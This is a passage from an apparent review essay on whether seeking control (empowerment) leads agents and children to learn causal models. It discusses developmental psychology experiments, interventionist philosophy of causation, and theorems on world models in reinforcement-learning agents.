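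Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, used a toy that works much like the two lamps. Turning on a switch made two interlocking gears spin. In some trials one gear drove the other, in others the switch drove each gear separately, and in others each gear needed the other to spin. The experimenter took off one gear at a time, turned on the switch and showed the children whether the remaining gear spun. The children then chose the picture that showed how the toy worked. Between 55% and 60% of each group were right on both trials, while guessing would give about 11%. Other children, who could not see the switch, did no better than chance, since a gear might be still only because the switch was off.

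These children understood what the removals revealed, but the experimenter chose the removals. Lapidow and Walker let four- to six-year-olds choose which gear to take off, and the children clearly preferred the removal that revealed how the toy worked. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged five to eight experimented freely on a system structured as either a common cause or one of two chains. Their interventions became more informative with age, and from six or seven they could identify a chain. A desire for information explains these choices at least as directly as a desire for control.

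### Actions with hidden causes

The argument assumes that actions are interventions, which is not always true. Woodward gives the example of a badly designed drug trial in which the experimenter unknowingly lets the patients' health influence who gets the drug.

Suppose the drug does nothing. Of 100 patients, 50 have a mild illness, from which 90% recover, and 50 have a severe one, from which 30% recover. The experimenter gives the drug to 40 of the mild cases and 10 of the severe ones. Of the 50 treated patients, 39 recover, and of the 50 untreated patients, 21 do. In these records, treatment and recovery have a mutual information of 0.10 bits because the severity of the illness influenced both, but the experimenter has no control over recovery. If the experimenter had decided each patient's treatment by coin toss, about 60% of both groups would have recovered.

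Gopnik and her colleagues accept that actions differ from ideal interventions, but reply that in many circumstances deliberate actions meet the conditions well enough. Woodward supports this by suggesting that people treat their voluntary actions as interventions by default and that this usually works. Someone who flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a light respond each time will usually be right to conclude that the switch controls it. The habit sometimes misleads, as when Woodward put a key in his car door just before a neighbouring car's alarm went off and had the strong impression that he had caused it. He presents the default tendency as a conjecture that psychologists should test.

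A defender of the thesis could add that empowerment, strictly defined, is zero for the useless drug, just as it is for the dead button. But the experimenter has only the records. According to Salge and colleagues, one can calculate empowerment from observed actions and outcomes only after ruling out any common cause and any influence of the outcome on the action. So the learner has to answer a causal question before it can trust its measure of control.

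Rewarding varied actions is not enough either. The experimenter's choices varied a great deal, but they needed to vary independently of the patients' health. A baby's kicks or an untrained agent's random movements may meet this condition better than skilled behaviour, which responds to circumstances. If so, the link between control and causal learning could weaken as an agent becomes more competent, unless the agent deliberately experiments.

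A learner that seeks only control can also miss a cause. In another of Woodward's examples, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the overall risk, and such a learner might conclude that the pill and thrombosis were unrelated. The direct effect appears only when the learner varies the pill while holding pregnancy fixed, just as holding one lamp off revealed the wiring. Woodward defines a direct cause by such combinations of interventions.

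### From a better model to more control

Gopnik's claim that an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment depends on the definition of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment, in the standard definition, is a property of the agent's situation and not of its policy. Under that definition, learning how a light switch works does not change the agent's empowerment.

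The claim is more plausible if it concerns the control an agent can actually exercise. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), which cites Gopnik's work, distinguishes this from the most control possible in a given situation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, instead calculate empowerment from the observations an agent expects after each action, so the result depends on the agent's beliefs.

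Wilson and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or receive a shock. Suppose the cue tells it which side the cheese is on. Before consulting the cue, the agent expects cheese half the time whichever way it turns, so its choice gives it no control over which of the two it gets. Afterwards, although the maze is unchanged, the same choice gives it 1 bit of control.

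Salge and colleagues state the general result that an agent that can tell which situation it is in has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that can't, and often more. This supports Gopnik's claim only in part, because learning which situation one is in is not the same as learning what causes what. The agent in the maze, for example, needed to learn only where the cheese was.

An accurate model can also lower an agent's estimate of its empowerment. The dial with eight positions that lands at random is an example. An agent that has tried each position only once will typically overestimate its control, and further trials will bring the estimate down towards zero. The agent loses no real control, but if its reward is its own estimate, learning the truth reduces the reward.

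### From more control to a better model

Gopnik herself raises an objection to the converse claim that increasing empowerment improves the causal model. Philosophers say that a belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, because it should change to match the world, while a desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, because it is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Gopnik observes that empowerment can increase in either direction. Scientists gain control by understanding the world better, and engineers gain it by changing the world.

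Engineers may even create causal relations. Pressing a pedal did not cause acceleration until someone built a car with a gas pedal. Social conventions can create them too. Gopnik can cause a hundred students to arrive at the same place at the same time by emailing them that class starts at four in room 100.

The designer of the gas pedal needed to understand causes, but a driver gains most of the control it provides without understanding the engine. An agent can gain control with even less knowledge by moving to a better state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) analyses the connection between empowerment and structurally central states, which give an agent broad access to future outcomes. An agent could reach such a state by following a fixed state-action mapping, and it would then have more options without a better causal model.

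Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning researchers usually treat empowerment as a feature of states that an agent moves towards. They reply that building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to increase empowerment, and quote Francis Bacon on the meeting of human knowledge and human power. That is plausible for a person over a lifetime, since a good model can be useful in many places and a good location is useful only while one is there. But in a small maze that never changes, an agent might gain all the empowerment it can by walking to the centre. The reply also weakens the thesis, because a claim about the most effective route to control is empirical and could be true in some environments and false in others, whereas Gopnik's original wording describes a necessary connection in at least one direction.

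Gopnik allows the causal model to be implicit, which makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. If any behaviour that reliably produces control counts as an implicit causal model, then an agent that learns to gain control improves its model by definition. The table of actions in the locked room would also count, even though it failed as soon as the door moved. A causal model can explain transfer only if it predicts the results of interventions that the agent has not yet tried.

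### Causes out of reach

The moon causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. Learning this improves people's understanding without giving them any control over the tides. Gopnik replies that the intervention can be theoretical. Saying that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if we could change the moon's position. Woodward agrees that causal relations can hold even if no human could ever carry out the intervention.

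This is a good defence of the interventionist definition, but it does not explain why a learner rewarded for control would study the moon. Knowing the tides gives sailors more choice about where they can go, but a printed tide table would give them the same choice without their knowing what causes the tides.

Gopnik's account of development suggests how a learner might progress from understanding the effects of its own actions to understanding causes it cannot control, like the moon. She and the psychologist Mariel Goddu propose that causal understanding passes through three stages, both in evolution and in childhood. The learner starts with a first-person perspective, connecting its own actions with their results. It then gains a third-person perspective and also learns from the results of other people's actions. Finally, it gains an impersonal perspective and understands causal relations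 that hold whether or not anyone acts.

Woodward distinguishes similar levels, and uses a thought experiment by the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call to show how large the last step is. An ape sees the wind shake a branch so that fruit falls. If the ape understood that the moving branch made the fruit fall, it could shake the branch itself or pull on a vine attached to it. Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded to see an ape do this after only watching the wind. As of 2007, nobody had run the experiment. Human children appear to take this step by age four. Two-year-olds infer causes from another person's deliberate actions but not from objects that move by themselves, while four-year-olds can do both.

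According to Gopnik, empowerment may apply at all three stages. But the usual definition covers only the agent's own actions. If A in the formula stands for another person's action, the mutual information measures that person's control, which may still be useful to a child who can copy the action. At the impersonal stage, A would have to stand for something like the position of the moon. Information theory has a quantity that allows this, called causal information flow, which measures how much intervening on one variable affects another. Salge and colleagues derive empowerment from it. Extended this far, the measure agrees with the interventionist idea of a cause almost by definition. But it no longer measures anyone's control, so it cannot explain why a learner would want to discover causes. Gopnik introduced empowerment partly to supply that motive.

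### The missing formal link

Yiu and colleagues admit that neither causal graphs nor reinforcement learning fully captures the connection they propose. In a causal graph, an intervention has no causes within the system, whereas real experimenters choose interventions because of what they already believe. For example, a child might hold lamp A off because she suspects that it lights lamp B. Reinforcement learning includes the choice of action, but according to Yiu and colleagues it typically takes its world model from outside and has no formal means of building one from the agent's actions. They write that people go back and forth between building models and acting, and that a formal bridge between the two theories "would be very desirable".

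The conflict with causal graphs may be less serious than it appears. A clean intervention on a lamp must not depend on the lamps or on anything else that affects them. The child's suspicion can prompt the experiment without violating this condition, as long as the suspicion doesn't affect the lamps in some other way. The graph lacks an account of how the suspicion leads the child to choose that experiment.

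*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a single formalism to describe how an agent and its environment influence each other. It defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its actions, and proves that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. It also proves that an agent cannot maximise both its plasticity and its empowerment over the same interval, because their sum has an upper limit set by the number of possible actions and observations and the length of the interval.

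Abel and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives the most new information. At the other end the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most control but gets no new information from the light. They suggest that agents might alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment, which resembles the back-and-forth that Yiu and colleagues describe.

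Plasticity, however, measures the effect of observations on behaviour, not causal learning. It is always zero in a deterministic environment. A child who worked out the wiring of the two lamps would have shown no plasticity, because nothing about the lamps is random. Abel and colleagues note that one could instead measure the effect of observations on an agent's internal state, and they leave a full causal account of both quantities to later work.

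Published criticism of Gopnik's thesis is hard to find, and researchers who cite it have mostly built on it. Work that combines causal models with empowerment has tended to formalise the less contentious half of the connection. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, defines empowerment as

E = max I(a; s′ | s, M)

where M is a causal mask, a learned record of which variables affect which. The agent uses its causal knowledge to find out what it can control. The formula does not describe how seeking control would produce the mask.

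## What has been proved about control, transfer and world models

Theorems now cover some of the steps by which seeking control could lead to reusable knowledge. Some assume an agent that already copes with many new situations, and show that its choices contain a model of its environment. Others assume an agent that maximises empowerment, and show what its internal representations can ignore.

### Adapting to a changed environment

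Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent could adapt to changes in its environment without knowing what causes what. Their agent makes a single decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on variables connected by a causal graph. The changes are interventions on these variables, such as fixing one or choosing at random between several changes. The agent knows what kind of intervention took place but cannot practise afterwards. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

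They proved that if the agent has no regret under any such intervention, its decisions determine the causal graph and all its probabilities, at least for the variables that affect the payoff. The theorem requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. It also requires that the decision leave the variables unchanged, as a weather forecast leaves the weather unchanged. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

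For example, suppose an agent bets on whether lamp B is lit, without seeing lamp A or lamp B, and wins 1 if it is right. Lamp A is lit half the time. B is lit 90% of the time when A is lit, and 20% of the time when A is dark. If A influences B, switching A off leaves B lit 20% of the time, so the agent should bet that B is dark. But the same probabilities would fit if B influenced A instead. B would then still be lit 55% of the time after A was switched off, so the agent should bet that B is lit. An agent that bets correctly after every intervention must have the direction of influence right, at least implicitly.

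A single bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. To measure it, Richens and Everitt mix two interventions. Someone switches A off with probability q and otherwise switches B on. The agent knows q but not which intervention happened. B is then lit with probability 1 − 0.8q, so an optimal agent changes its bet when q reaches 0.625. From that value, an observer can calculate that B is lit with probability 1 − 0.5/0.625, or 20%, when A is off. Repeating the procedure with A switched on gives 90%, and the difference reveals the arrow from A to B.

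The switching point is less exact if the agent makes mistakes. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent could change its bet anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, and the observer's estimate of the 20% could be anything from 11% to 27%. Richens and Everitt proved that when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. Weak arrows may also be missing from the recovered graph.

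Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with the correct causal model, with no common causes missing, can work out the best decision after any intervention. A nearly correct model gives nearly the best decisions. In this setting, knowing the causal model and being able to adapt without practice are therefore equivalent. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To keep making good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

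The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's actions don't change the environment, which excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt made this restriction to simplify the proofs and expect the results to extend beyond it. They also require the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and an agent that copes with fewer changes may know only part of the causal graph. The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could acquire the model. Training in many environments rewards causal knowledge, but if the training data fit several graphs, no reward can make the agent learn the right one.

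### Reaching many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees which state it is in, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

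Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then one can estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, and the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

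The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice changes. Suppose a worn lock opens on 70% of attempts. The agent must make ten attempts, aiming for either at most r openings or more than r, and it succeeds if the result matches its aim. An optimal agent aims for more than r when r is 6 or less, and for at most r when r is 7 or more, because the median number of openings is 7. The switch at 7 shows that the lock's success rate is between about 65% and 74%. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%.

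Goals that concern only the next step reveal much less. To open a door immediately, an agent needs to know which key works most often but not how often it works. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at all such goals, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

They also tested an agent that broke the theorem's main assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals of every depth they tried, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Even so, the recovered model's average error was low, and it fell as the agent mastered longer goals.

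The theorem shows that one can calculate a world model from the agent's policy, but not whether the agent itself uses such a model to plan. An agent that only looked up its action for each state in a huge set of tables, one per goal, could also meet the theorem's conditions. In the locked room, the table for opening the door reveals little about the rest of the room, but tables for enough different goals would together reveal all 300 transitions.

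That model is still weaker than a causal graph. Richens and colleagues point out that if a state has two variables and one affects the other within the same time step, the transition probabilities almost always fit an arrow in either direction. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing the direction, but it needs to know the direction when someone intervenes on one of the variables. Adapting to changed environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals, as the locked room illustrated.

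### Average performance and memory

Richens and colleagues assume the agent does well at every goal, never acts at random and sees the full state. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes all three assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends Richens and colleagues' theorem.

Nayebi's proofs rest on a calculation about bets. If an event has an 80% chance, betting against it wins a quarter as often as betting on it, so a wrong bet loses 75% of the achievable success. An agent that loses 5% on average can therefore make the wrong bet no more than 6.7% of the time. The general formula is

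δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where δ is the fraction of achievable success that the agent loses, w is its probability of making the wrong bet, and m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. Bets on events close to 50% reveal little, because mistakes on them cost almost nothing.

For goals like the one with the worn lock, this limits the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. One version of the limit is 1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄, plus a term that shrinks faster than the first as n grows, where n is the number of attempts in each goal and δ̄ is the average loss. The agent can fail badly at some goals as long as it does well on average.

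How much of this model is causal depends on whether the agent's actions are interventions. If they are, the policy contains approximate answers about what would happen if the agent took a particular action. Any difference between what follows an action and what the action causes carries over into the model. In the badly designed drug trial, that difference accounted for all of the drug's apparent effect. The theorem assumes there are no hidden causes like the one in that trial, so it cannot justify Gopnik's premise that actions are good enough interventions.

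Even a perfect model of the effects of actions leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose each of two levers opens a gate half the time, and the agent can pull only one lever a day. The agent's experience would be the same whether the levers work on the same days or on opposite days, so if the left lever fails today, the agent cannot know whether the right one would have worked. Nayebi proved that transition probabilities do not, in general, determine the answers to such counterfactual questions.

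When the agent sees only part of the state, it also needs memory. Suppose that in the two rooms with identical levers, pushing the lever up turns the light on 90% of the time in one room and 10% in the other. An agent that cannot remember which room it entered has to bet the same way in both, and however it bets, it loses 44% of the achievable success on average. An agent that loses less than this must have a memory that distinguishes the rooms.

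In this setting, these bets show which outcome is more likely but not its probability. Nayebi recovers the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the root-mean-square error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

None of these proofs involves an intrinsic reward. They start from what the agent can do, however it learned to do it. Keller and colleagues read the theorems about many goals as covering intrinsic goals too, and the proofs indeed do not depend on who sets the goals. But the agent must already be able to reach a wide range of goals, and four skills that lead to the four corners of a room are far from enough. Task rewards would work just as well if there were enough tasks. The results therefore weaken Gopnik's contrast. A reward for one task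 may teach only a state-action mapping, but an agent that masters enough multi-step tasks in one environment must have a policy that contains a predictive model.

### Which skills maximise empowerment

The theorems about empowerment build on a geometric result from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2022). A policy's probabilities of leading to each future state can be plotted as a point. With three possible states, every point lies in a triangle, and at each corner one state is certain. The points for all the policies an agent could follow form a shape with straight sides. As Bastankhah and colleagues explain, an agent that maximises empowerment uses only policies at the corners of that shape. Its skills never include a policy whose probabilities are a blend of other policies' probabilities, because an observer would find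 it harder to tell which skill the agent was using.

Leaving out blends does no harm on a task with a fixed reward, since a blend's reward is the average of its components' rewards. But an agent can also maximise empowerment without using every corner. Suppose it chooses once between four actions, which can lead to a pit, a shelter or a well. A later task gives rewards of −10 for the pit, 1 for the shelter and 2 for the well.

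| Action | Pit | Shelter | Well | Probability of use at maximum empowerment | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.34 | −10 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.5 |

The maximum is 1.43 bits, and the agent reaches it without using action 4. No mixture of the other three actions produces the same results as action 4, which is the best action for the task. An agent that kept only its empowerment-maximising skills would have to learn action 4 from scratch.

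### Jumping, crouching and doors

Bastankhah and colleagues split the information that the discriminator needs to identify a skill into a forward representation of the starting state and a backward representation of the final state. They assume that both are minimal, meaning that two states have different representations only if the difference helps to identify the skill.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns states that offer the same possibilities through different actions. For example, in one version of a game, button A makes the character jump and button B makes it crouch, and in a second version the buttons are swapped. According to the theorem, every skill that an empowerment-maximising agent uses has the same effect in both versions. With a jumping skill, the agent presses A in one version and B in the other. The two starting states also have the same forward representation.

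The proof uses the geometric result. If a skill jumps in the first version and crouches in the second, then as the agent keeps returning to the two states, its future looks partly like a consistent jumper's and partly like a consistent croucher's. The skill is a blend of the two, so the agent never uses it.

This argument works only if the agent can return to both states. If each episode involves just one version, a skill that jumps in the first version and crouches in the second is as easy to recognise as a consistent one, provided the other skill does the reverse. Consistent skills are then one of several equally good solutions. In Bastankhah and colleagues' own test, each episode took place in only one of two rooms, and the same action moved the agent twice as far in the second room. The representations of matching positions still became similar early in training, perhaps because treating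 the rooms alike was easier for the neural network to learn.

Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that an agent would not need to relearn its skills when the button layout changes. The theorem supports this only for an agent that has already maximised its empowerment with both layouts. It does not imply that an agent trained on one layout could use the other without practice.

The forward and backward representations can group states differently. Suppose an agent walks up to a door that is open half the time and locked the other half. The same steps lead to both states, so whether the door is open or locked doesn't help identify which skill the agent was using. The two states therefore have the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the open door gives the agent more control over what happens next.

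Existing methods generally use one representation for both purposes. Bastankhah and colleagues show how this can reduce empowerment, using a small example where an agent can reach either of two states that offer the same future. Giving the two states the same backward representation reduced the agent's empowerment from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero, because the discriminator could not tell which state the agent had reached.

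### What the representations ignore and keep

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the features of a state into those an agent controls, those it does not control but that affect what it can do, and those irrelevant to control. A sailor controls her boat's position, and the wind affects where she can go. The static on her radio is irrelevant because it neither responds to her steering nor affects the boat. The researchers proved that at least one way of maximising empowerment does not depend on any irrelevant features.

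Reacting to static cannot create new outcomes for the boat. If the sailor turns left whenever the static is loud, she could get the same spread of outcomes by turning left at random equally often. The static also carries no information about which skill she is using. Some policies that maximise empowerment may still react to the static, so to rule them out, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that among policies with the same results, the agent uses one whose actions depend as little as possible on the state. The theorem also covers the ordinary noisy TV, but not the TV with a remote control, because the agent's button presses affect the picture.

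Bastankhah and colleagues proved that the representations sometimes lose relevant features as well as irrelevant ones. Suppose an agent reaches two states in the same way. In both, action 1 leads to room J and action 2 leads to room L. Action 0 leads to room J 20% of the time in one state and 50% in the other, and otherwise to room L. At maximum empowerment the agent uses only actions 1 and 2, so the two states have the same forward representation and the same backward representation. This need not hurt the agent's performance, because action 0 only mixes the outcomes of the other two. But a causal world model should predict what action 0 would do in each state, which is impossible from representations that don't distinguish the states.

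Under stronger conditions, the backward representation keeps all the relevant information. The relevant part of the environment must be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be a starting point from which the agent can reach either in exactly n steps. If the agent then maximises empowerment over n steps, the backward representation distinguishes every pair of states that differ in a relevant feature, so it contains enough information to learn a policy for any reward that depends on those features.

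A representation learned from a task reward has no such guarantee. Bastankhah and colleagues tested bisimulation, which groups states by the rewards they lead to. When the reward depended only on an agent's horizontal position in a maze, the learned representation became much less sensitive to its vertical position. This is close to what Gopnik's claim would predict, since the agent would need its vertical position as soon as the task changed.

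### Tests with noise and images

Bastankhah and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated environments, using an existing skill-learning method called METRA. They added 5 noise inputs to the 2 coordinates of a maze, and 10 to the 29 inputs of a four-legged robot. In the third, a robot in a kitchen, the agent received 64-by-64-pixel colour images along with a 10-by-10 patch of coloured noise. The noise changed gradually but had no effect on anything else.

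In all three environments, the learned representations varied at least roughly 1,000 times more with the relevant inputs than with the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues then froze the representations and trained new agents on them using task rewards. These agents earned substantially more reward than agents that received the raw, noisy inputs. In the maze, a linear formula recovered both coordinates almost perfectly from the representation. Representations trained with noise that was independent from one moment to the next also filtered out correlated noise, which was absent from training.

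How an agent collects its data affects what it learns, as a comparison with another method, AC-State, shows. AC-State learns a representation by predicting which action led from one state to another. This representation largely excluded the noise when 95% of the behaviour in the training data was independent of it, but included more noise as that share fell to 60% and then 20%. This happens because the noise helps to predict actions that depend on it. An agent that seeks empowerment has no need to base its actions on the noise, so it can collect suitable data for itself.

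Bisimulation ignored noise that was independent from one moment to the next, but not noise that changed gradually, because its predictive model could forecast that noise and included it in the state. Empowerment has an advantage here over methods that try to predict everything. But these tests changed the rewards, the noise and the scale of actions. They did not change how one relevant variable affects another, which is the kind of change that requires a causal model.

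### The missing step

The theorems about empowerment assume that the agent sees the full state, that the discriminator is perfect and that the representations are minimal. The last assumption may matter least in practice. METRA does not explicitly encourage minimal representations, yet its representations still excluded the noise when Bastankhah and colleagues enlarged the discriminator to eight layers and the policy from two layers to five. The researchers have not analysed agents that see only part of the state.

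Even if all the assumptions hold, an agent can know which features are relevant without knowing how they affect one another. In the two-lamp example, an agent that can only press the button has the same two skills and the same perfect discriminator under either wiring, so nobody could recover the wiring from its representations. Bastankhah and colleagues say it is unclear whether the representations are enough to recover the full causal structure of the relevant features, or how useful the resulting model would be.

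Combining the two sets of theorems would require a proof that seeking empowerment makes an agent good at reaching many goals or adapting to many interventions. It may not always do so. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof require an agent to know how often an unreliable lock opens, but an agent that maximises empowerment prefers actions with distinct, predictable results and may never take an unreliable action, even when a later task needs it.

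Gopnik's claim links a drive for control to a causal model, and a causal model to transfer. The second link has stronger mathematical support because Richens and Everitt proved it in both directions, though only for decisions that leave the environment unchanged. These theorems do not establish the first link.

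## Controlled experiments with infants, children and adults

Psychologists have looked for a link between control and causal learning in people, beginning with babies a few weeks old. In the 1960s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a silk belt from her six-week-old son's foot to the mobile above him to stop him crying. He kicked more whenever the belt was attached. In her 1969 study, two-month-olds doubled or tripled their kicking within minutes. According to Sen and Gredebäck's *Making the World Behave* (2021), a reviewer dismissed this as "something a cockroach could learn". The remark reflects the main difficulty with these experiments, which is that ordinary reward learning might explain the results.

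The standard procedure has three phases. For the first three minutes, a ribbon connects the infant's leg to an empty stand, to measure baseline kicking. For the next nine minutes, the ribbon connects the leg to the mobile, which moves more when the infant kicks more. Then the experimenter moves the ribbon back to the empty stand for another three minutes.

Rovee-Collier and her colleagues found that infants kicked more only with the leg attached to the ribbon. When the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other leg, the infants switched legs too. General excitement would not explain this switch. Jean Piaget had watched his two-month-old son shake toys in a similar way and thought the movements expressed joy.

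By 1979, Rovee-Collier thought that control over the mobile had become the reward, rather than anything the mobile did. Yiu and colleagues interpret this as an empowerment reward. But the infants' switching legs doesn't show that control was the reward. If infants simply like to watch a mobile move, ordinary reward learning will strengthen whichever kick moves it, and this requires only a state-action mapping.

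### Is the reward movement or control?

Yiu and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that infants want control. In some studies from the 1970s, infants turned their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow to move a mobile or switch on a pattern of lights. They kept doing this after they had largely stopped watching, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. Infants who turned their heads for the pleasure of seeing the lights would presumably have kept looking at them. However, the head-turning could have been a habit that outlasted the reward that formed it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

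The psychologist J. S. Watson reported in 1972 that infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did. Both groups saw something move, so movement alone does not explain their pleasure. But infants who control a mobile can also predict when it will move, and they might enjoy predicting correctly rather than being in control. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a mobile that always moved just after a tone, whatever the infant did, because infants could predict its movement but not control it.

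Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) made the most detailed recordings in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, using motion-capture cameras to track the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months. They added a phase in which the experimenter moved the mobile regardless of the infant's kicks.

| Phase | Average foot movement, in metres per minute |
|---|---|
| Experimenter moves the mobile | 6.07 |
| First minute with the foot connected | 6.42 |
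| Each infant's most active minute with the foot connected | 10.12 |
| After disconnection, with the mobile still | 10.30 |

Foot movement fell by 34% when the experimenter first set the mobile moving. Sloan and colleagues take this as evidence that a moving mobile does not simply reward or stimulate kicking. The drop is evidence against stimulation, but it is weaker evidence against reward, because a reward strengthens the action that precedes it, and in this phase no particular action preceded the mobile's movement.

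The later rise is also less impressive than it looks in the table. A 34% fall to 6.07 implies a starting level of roughly 9.2 metres a minute, about a tenth below the peak. Sloan and colleagues also chose each infant's most active minute after the fact, and random fluctuations alone would make that minute look active. The high level of movement after disconnection doesn't have this problem, and they interpret it as an attempt to restore the connection. But every infant went through the phases in the same order, so growing restlessness may have contributed.

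### Kicking and keeping still

While connected to the mobile, the infants typically moved for about 3.2 seconds and then paused for about 2.3. Yiu and colleagues argue that ordinary reward learning cannot explain the pauses, since the mobile stops whenever the infant does. They describe the alternation as a strategy that increases empowerment but reduces immediate reward.

In a simplified model where the infant is either kicking or still and the mobile moves exactly when the infant kicks, the typical pattern nearly maximises the mutual information between the infant's behaviour and the mobile's. This mutual information equals the entropy of the infant's behaviour. Kicking 90% of the time would give 0.47 bits, and kicking half the time would give the maximum of 1 bit. The typical durations amount to kicking 58% of the time, which gives 0.98 bits.

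Strictly, though, the infant has 1 bit of empowerment as soon as the experimenter ties the ribbon, no matter how often it kicks, because the definition uses the best possible distribution of actions. The pauses help the infant discover that control. Sloan and colleagues point out that an infant who moved without stopping could not rule out another cause of the mobile's movement. A desire for information would therefore produce the same pauses as a desire for control.

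The pauses may not reflect either desire. Infants also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile. Once an infant was connected to the mobile, a kick would move it, and the infant would freeze on seeing it move. The mobile would then stop, and the infant would start moving again. Sloan and colleagues attribute the alternation between moving and pausing to both this reaction and a drive to explore. A simple reaction to unfamiliar movement could thus give an infant balanced evidence about its own influence without any plan to collect it.

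Infants differed greatly. One boy alternated for the first minute, rested for about 25 seconds, and then kicked almost continuously at varying speeds. He later settled on short, forceful kicks that each turned the mobile about twice. This looks like increasing control, since the mobile's speed depended on the strength of his kicks. A girl in the same study increased her activity only slowly and was still exploring the connection between her movements and the mobile after six minutes. By the traditional criterion, a rise in kicking to 150% of the starting rate, both had simply learned that kicking worked.

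### When the mobile stops responding

Simulations have made the cockroach objection precise. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a "babybot" that treated the mobile's movement as a reward and strengthened the limb movements that preceded it. Like infants, the babybot came to move the connected limb more. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) therefore treats this increase as weak evidence for a sense of agency, since an agent with no causal model can produce it.

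Researchers have therefore turned to the last phase, after disconnection. Infants often kick even more for a short time before giving up, which psychologists call an extinction burst, whereas simple reward learning predicts a steady decline. In another study by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues, infants aged three to four and a half months learned to produce sights and sounds by moving a limb. After the experimenters broke the connection, scalp electrodes showed that some infants registered the absence of the expected effect. Only those infants showed a pronounced burst of movement in the limb that had produced it.

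In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) simulated an agent that discovers which limb moves a mobile. For each limb, the agent compares how the mobile behaves after that limb moves with how it behaves overall. The greater the difference, the more often the agent moves the limb. The agent also tends to repeat actions whose results surprise it, which produces an extinction burst. They chose the weight given to surprise to fit published data on infants, so the close match shows that such an agent can behave like an infant, but not that infants use the same mechanism.

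In a proposed experiment that could distinguish the explanations, the mobile moves on its own and stops whenever the infant moves the connected limb. In simulation, an agent rewarded by the mobile's movement learned to keep that limb still and move the others. The causal agent moved the connected limb more than the others, because that limb affected the mobile. Nobody has yet tried this experiment on infants. If they behaved like the causal agent, enjoyment of a moving mobile could not explain their behavior.

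In another simulation, a limb movement made the mobile's position less predictable. An agent that looked for actions that reduce uncertainty failed to detect its influence on the mobile, but the causal agent detected it. This failure doesn't count against empowerment, because the action and the outcome still had high mutual information. One could usually tell from the mobile whether the limb had moved.

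The mobile experiments have two further weaknesses as evidence for Gopnik's claim. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect appears less robust in laboratories than in infants' homes, where most of the early studies took place. The experiments also provide little evidence of transfer. Sen and Gredebäck report that three-month-olds could remember a mobile for a week after training but distinguished it from a new one. The infants may have learned only about that particular mobile.

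### Learning from someone else's actions

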